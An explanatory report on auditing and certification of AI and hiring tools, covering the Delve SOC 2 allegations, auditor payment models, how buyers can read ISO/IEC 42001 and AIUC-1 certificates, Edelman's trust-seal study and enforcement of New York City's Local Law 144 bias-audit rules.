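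Delve, an American startup founded in 2023, sells software that helps companies prepare for security audits. Many of its customers want a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accounting firm gives an opinion on a company's controls. A SOC 2 report is not a certification, as Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* points out, but buyers use it in much the same way.

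In March 2026 an anonymous writer, who claimed to work for a former client of the AI start-up Delve, accused the company of fraud. Sherry's *The Delve Scandal*, published in the business magazine *Inc.*, reports that the accusations included fabricated evidence of board meetings and tests, and audit reports with identical wording. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) also reports an allegation that supposedly American auditors were fronts for dubious certification businesses abroad. The start-up accelerator Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory.

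Delve denies the accusations, and its founders called them a "coordinated smear campaign". In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, the company says that it issues no reports, that independent licensed auditors test the controls and sign the opinions, and that customers may bring their own auditor. It attributes the similar wording to standard controls and describes its pre-filled minutes as templates for customers to correct. The trade publication Corporate Compliance Insights stressed that the allegations were unproven.

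The public evidence is inconclusive. Similar wording proves little by itself, because companies with the same controls will describe them alike. Identical test results at companies with different systems would be much more damaging. According to Sherry, one client, Wispr Flow, reviewed its own practices and found gaps between policy and implementation. A poor audit would leave such gaps, but they also appear at well-audited companies when staff stop following a procedure.

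Even by Delve's own account, the arrangement puts pressure on auditors. Customers could choose an auditor from Delve's network, and Delve had built its business on speed, so an auditor who took months over each client would have suited it poorly. Delve also describes a draft report that customers edit before auditors test the controls. A client normally writes some parts of a SOC 2 report, such as the description of its system, but an auditor who starts from a finished draft has to contradict its conclusion to report a failure.

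Delve later offered customers a free second audit and moved its exchanges with auditors into channels that customers can read. This openness is an improvement, but the second audit would be more credible if someone other than Delve selected the auditor.

### Other ways to pay and to check

*Frontier AI Auditing* lists several alternatives to payment by the company under audit, and warns that competition for such contracts can turn audits into rubber-stamping. It sees most promise in payment by insurers or regulators, but recommends none of the models because there is little evidence on how they perform. Two of its many co-authors work at AIUC, which would gain if insurers became the usual paymasters. Applied to the hiring agent, each model has a different weakness:

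| Who pays the auditor | What the payer wants | Weakness for the hiring agent |
|---|---|---|
| The firm | A certificate, quickly and cheaply | The auditor depends on a satisfied client |
| An insurer | An accurate estimate of insured losses | Wrongful rejections seldom lead to claims |
| A fund run by a regulator | Reliable evidence for enforcement | It needs a law and a competent regulator |
| Business customers, such as the retailer | An agent that works for them | Each waits for another to pay, and none speaks for the applicants |
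| An industry levy under independent management | Trust in the whole market | Firms may lobby for lenient criteria |

Paying auditors from a regulator's fund or an independent levy comes closest to the Gujarat design. But changing who pays would not be enough if the firm could still choose its auditor, because an auditor paid from a central fund still needs clients and will try to please whoever selects her.

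The paper also proposes an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that has overseen American company auditors since 2002. It would be a non-profit whose standards the government approves, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Such a body could also enforce standard contract terms for audits of the largest AI developers, where an outside evaluator may fear losing access to the next model if it publishes bad news. The accounting profession relies partly on peer review, in which one firm examines another's work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* reports new guidance for these reviewers as the volume of SOC 2 work grows. Peer reviewers know the work well, but they belong to the same profession and mostly examine files, so they are more likely to notice missing evidence than false evidence.

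Re-checks go further because they produce new evidence, and a scheme can introduce them without new legislation. If an auditor embellishes five reports in a year and each has a 20 per cent chance of a re-check, the probability that at least one is re-checked is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent. The cost is moderate. If a scheme re-checks 40 of its 200 certified firms each year, and each re-check takes four days at €1,500 a day, the annual total is €240,000, or €1,200 per certified firm.

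A scheme could also test its auditors with planted faults. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman, in which an inspector's supervisor secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. Nobody would release extra pollution to test an inspector, but software is easy to copy. With the hiring firm's consent, the scheme owner could prepare a copy of the agent that discards applications with career gaps, and give it to the auditor as the version to examine. If she approved it, the scheme owner would need to give her more training or look more closely at her other clients.

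The owner of a scheme that certifies hiring agents could collect the audit fees, assign each audit at random among accredited bodies, and have one in five repeated. A firm that disliked its assigned auditor could still leave for a scheme that let it choose, so random assignment is likely to last only if large buyers refuse certificates from auditors the client selected, or the law disallows them.

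## Reading a certificate and judging whether certification lowers risk

A buyer can refuse a weak certificate only if it can recognise one. The retail chain has a copy of the hiring firm's certificate and a sales page with logos. It needs seven facts to judge the certificate, and several of them are not on the certificate itself.

| What to check | Where to look | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
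| Object, version and use | The scope on the certificate | It names only "AI services", or a version the buyer does not use |
| Criteria and their date | The standard's number and year, or the scheme's edition | The scheme owner has since issued a stricter edition |
| Certification body and its accreditor | The accreditation body's public list | The accreditation covers other standards |
| Controls left out | The statement of applicability, in the version that the certificate cites | The client will not show it |
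| Latest test or surveillance audit | A report or letter from the client | It is older than the scheme's interval allows |
| Open nonconformities | The client's list, with deadlines | The same fault appears two years running |
| Current status | The certification body's register | The certificate is missing, suspended or out of date |

The scope of a certificate deserves the most time. AIUC-1, the scheme for AI agents, does not define "agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one and which one to certify. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser advises buyers to identify the agent, tools, model versions and data flows that the audit covered. A scope that mentions only "the agent" usually leaves out what the buyer's organisation will use. Zeltser also recommends asking what tests support the safety and society controls, since a vendor can meet some of these with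 documents alone.

To check accreditation, a buyer has to look up both the certification body and the standard. BSI, for example, names the British accreditation body UKAS and its Dutch counterpart RvA as its accreditors for ISO/IEC 42001. A buyer can check this claim against the accreditor's own schedule, but should look at the schedule's date. UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2022) for the audit firm Schellman dates from May 2022, a year and a half before ISO/IEC 42001 existed, so it can confirm Schellman's accreditation only for older standards. Schellman's accreditation for the AI standard came from ANAB, an American body.

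For the last check, anyone can search Schellman's *ISO Certificate Directory* by company name, certificate number or standard. If the certificate isn't listed, the buyer should ask the certification body directly. A missing entry does not prove fraud, because the certificate may be in a parent company's name.

Surveillance results and open nonconformities are confidential, so the buyer depends on the client to release them. A client can prepare by keeping a separate public version of its files without the sensitive details. In a case study by Schellman, its client StackAware describes doing this while giving the auditors access to the confidential files. The hiring firm could do the same with its statement of applicability.

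### A published entry

Genesys, which sells software for customer-service centres, lists its AI certification under the title *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*. The entry describes the standard and gives the type as "Certification" and the territorial relevance as "Global". "Global" more likely describes where the standard applies than the scope of the certification, though a hurried buyer could confuse the two.

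These details settle the standard and its edition. Before relying on the certificate, a buyer of an AI product from Genesys should also get answers to these questions:

- Does the scope include this product and the teams that develop it?
- Which body issued the certificate, and who accredits that body for ISO/IEC 42001?
- Which controls does the current statement of applicability leave out, and why?
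- When was the last surveillance audit, and which nonconformities are still open?
- Does the certification body list the certificate as valid today?
- Who has tested the product itself, in which version, and with what results?

Amazon's cloud division made the first question easy to answer in 2024 by listing the four services its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covered. The last question would remain even if the other answers were good, because an ISO/IEC 42001 audit does not test products.

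### How sellers overstate certificates

Certification bodies encourage buyers to read too much into a certificate. A brochure by BSI (2025) advertises ISO/IEC 42001 certification as a signal that an organisation "adheres to the highest standards of ethical and responsible AI use", but a certified firm may have set itself modest objectives. Schellman's case study makes a similar claim in its title, that StackAware "pioneers responsible AI" by becoming certified. Neither text calls a particular product safe, but a buyer who believes them will probably draw that conclusion.

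The Cloud Security Alliance's registry can make a product's certificate look as if it covers the whole company. In announcing the AIUC-1 mark in its registry, the Alliance promised that buyers could identify "providers that have demonstrated safe, secure, and reliable AI agents". The mark appears beside the provider's name, but the certificate usually covers one product, so a provider with one certified agent and five uncertified ones would look the same as a provider with six certified agents.

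A vendor of hiring tools wrote that a bias audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, quote this claim and point out that the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. An accurate claim would be that an auditor calculated selection rates by sex and race for a stated set of applicants. If a seller objects to that wording, the buyer should ask what further evidence the seller has.

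### Website trust seals

Even a certificate that passes all seven checks may belong to a scheme that attracts less trustworthy companies. Website trust seals are a good test of this because outsiders can measure how a website behaves. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, studied about half a million popular sites, some of which had a privacy seal from TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, or its competitor BBBOnLine.

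Edelman judged the sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company on whose advisory board he served. SiteAdvisor's software entered a new email address in each web form and counted the messages sent to that address. It also used virtual computers to install the programs that sites offered, then scanned for spyware.

| Group | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
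| No TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| No BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The difference remained when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type, and when he compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which can fail the tests in more ways.

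By Bayes' rule, a seal should increase a visitor's trust only if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones. Here 0.17 per cent of the trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38 per cent of the untrustworthy ones. A visitor who knew these figures should have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal.

Edelman attributes this to selection. TRUSTe relied largely on applicants' own statements, so dubious sites could get the seal easily and had good reason to want it. It had revoked only two certifications in ten years. BBBOnLine examined applicants more closely and required a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Its better result is encouraging but uncertain, since a random group of 287 sites would contain three or fewer bad ones about 7 per cent of the time. Its stricter checks also led to a backlog, and it issued only 631 certificates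 and later closed the programme to new applicants.

When an earlier version of the study appeared, TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion, replying that 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every certified site had to change something first. Both claims could be true without contradicting Edelman. Suppose 10 per cent of applicants behave badly, compared with 2.5 per cent of other sites, and the certifier gets half of them to reform. Then 5 per cent of certified sites are still bad, twice the rate elsewhere, although certification has halved the problem among applicants. Edelman's figures show whether a visitor should trust a site more because of its seal, but not whether sites improve when they get one.

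The tests also measured behaviour that TRUSTe's rules did not restrict, such as sending large amounts of email, so some of the 50 sites may have met every criterion. The fault would then lie with whoever wrote the criteria rather than with the auditor, but a visitor who received 400 unwanted messages a week would be no better off.

### Management-system certificates

With management systems, selection may work the other way, because well-run firms find the audit easier to pass. Certified firms that do better may have been better before they applied. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, accounted for this by comparing Californian companies that adopted ISO 9001 with similar companies that did not, nearly 1,000 in all. Adopters were much more likely to survive, and their sales, employment and wages grew faster than those of other surviving companies. Adopters'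 injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not.

Matching makes the comparison fairer, but it only accounts for differences recorded in the data. It could miss, for example, an ambitious new manager who both seeks the certificate and wins more customers. The clearest gains also went to the companies and their staff, so they are weak evidence that a certificate protects outsiders, such as the hiring firm's applicants.

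ISO/IEC 42001 is too recent to have produced many outcomes, but a scheme owner could design a good study now. If more firms applied than its auditors could visit, the owner could set the order of audits by lottery and send the same test applications to every firm's agent a year later. Because the order was random, a clear difference between early and late firms would be an effect of certification rather than selection.

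### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City has required audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023, under *Local Law 144 of 2021* (City of New York, 2021). Mayuga (2025), then head of the enforcing agency, told a council committee that an employer may use such a tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. The auditor must be independent, and the employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. If the retail chain has shops in New York, these duties fall on the chain, not on the hiring firm.

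For a tool that selects people, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. For a tool that scores people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The second calculation can miss large differences among the top scorers. Suppose 500 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply to a retailer, and 250 from each score above the median. The published ratio is 1. If the retailer interviews only the top 100, and 80 of those belong to group A, the ratio of the two groups' interview rates is 0.25.

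The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of these, but not age or disability. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and comply, though other discrimination laws still apply. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules leave the auditor to work out how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The auditor may exclude data from certain periods if the audit discloses this.

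### How many employers published an audit

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits, as a job seeker would. The students searched in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each employer, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit.

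The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, which applies only if the tool's output is the sole basis for a decision, outweighs every other criterion or overrules a human conclusion. Each employer judges for itself whether it meets one of these conditions. Two retailers could use the same hiring agent, and only the one whose recruiters gave its recommendation more weight than any other criterion would need an audit. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law, is exempt or uses no such tool.

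Nearly all the ratios in the published audits were above the usual 0.8 threshold. This is poor evidence that hiring tools are fair, because employers with bad results have a reason to keep them private. A low ratio could help a rejected applicant sue, while the fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups.

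### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent more than a year collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They collected 116 audits from 44 reports, and found audits for only about 2 per cent of the 500 largest American companies. In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8.

That figure is compatible with the earlier study, which counted individual ratios rather than whole audits. If 4 per cent of ratios are low and an audit contains 20 independent ones, the chance that at least one is low is 1 − 0.96²⁰, or 56 per cent. Without a rule for combining the ratios, a seller can truthfully advertise that almost all its results are good even though most audits contain a bad one.

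Missing data makes the ratios less certain still. In 83 per cent of the audits, the auditor did not know the sex or race of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could move a ratio. Suppose a tool selected 30 of 100 applicants known to belong to group B, and 30 per cent of group A, so the reported ratio is 1. Another 40 applicants did not state their group:

- If all 40 belonged to group B and the tool rejected them, group B's rate is 30/140, or 21 per cent, and the ratio is 0.71.
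- If all 40 belonged to group B and the tool selected them, the rate is 70/140, or 50 per cent, and the ratio is 1.67.

Under such extreme assumptions, 70 per cent of the published ratios that the researchers could do the calculation for might have been below 0.8. If the missing applicants resembled the known ones in sex and race, the share would be 28 per cent. The true share is probably closer to 28 per cent, but people who decline to state their race may differ from those who do.

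Some audits contained hardly any information about the employer's own hiring. The law lets auditors pool data from many employers, so the report a company posts on its website may include few of its own applicants or none. The law also permits artificial test data if there is too little real data, and 16 per cent of reports used it. In some cases the auditor generated the applicants' scores at random, and it is hard to see how such scores could reveal bias in the tool.

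Comparing years was difficult too. The researchers found 2024 successors for 13 of 25 reports from 2023. Some employers or auditors replaced the old report at the same web address. Without a version number, a reader could not tell whether a better ratio came from a better tool or from different applicants.

### The state comptroller's review

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city agency had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

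The agency relied mainly on complaints, but complaints often failed to reach it. When the comptroller's staff rang the city's hotline as a test, 75 per cent of the calls about hiring tools were misdirected. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was advised to complain to the employer. They work for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and gains from stricter enforcement, but their account agrees with DLA Piper's on the main findings.

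The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to look for violations that nobody had complained about, or to study why it received so few complaints. Those refusals matter because an applicant who does not know that a tool rejected her will not know to complain.

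WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm's November warning to clients, reports that the agency has since gained a new commissioner with a larger budget, more staff and an interest in algorithmic decisions. It advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use.

Enforcing the present law can produce more audits, but not a judgement on whether a tool is good enough. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit every audit to the agency for a public archive, with the tool's version number, and keep old audits available. The retail chain could then see how the hiring agent's ratios changed between versions. A minimum ratio would provide a standard for judging whether a tool is good enough, but it would also give employers with poor results another reason to decide that the law does not apply to them. The city would therefore have to check those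 decisions as well.
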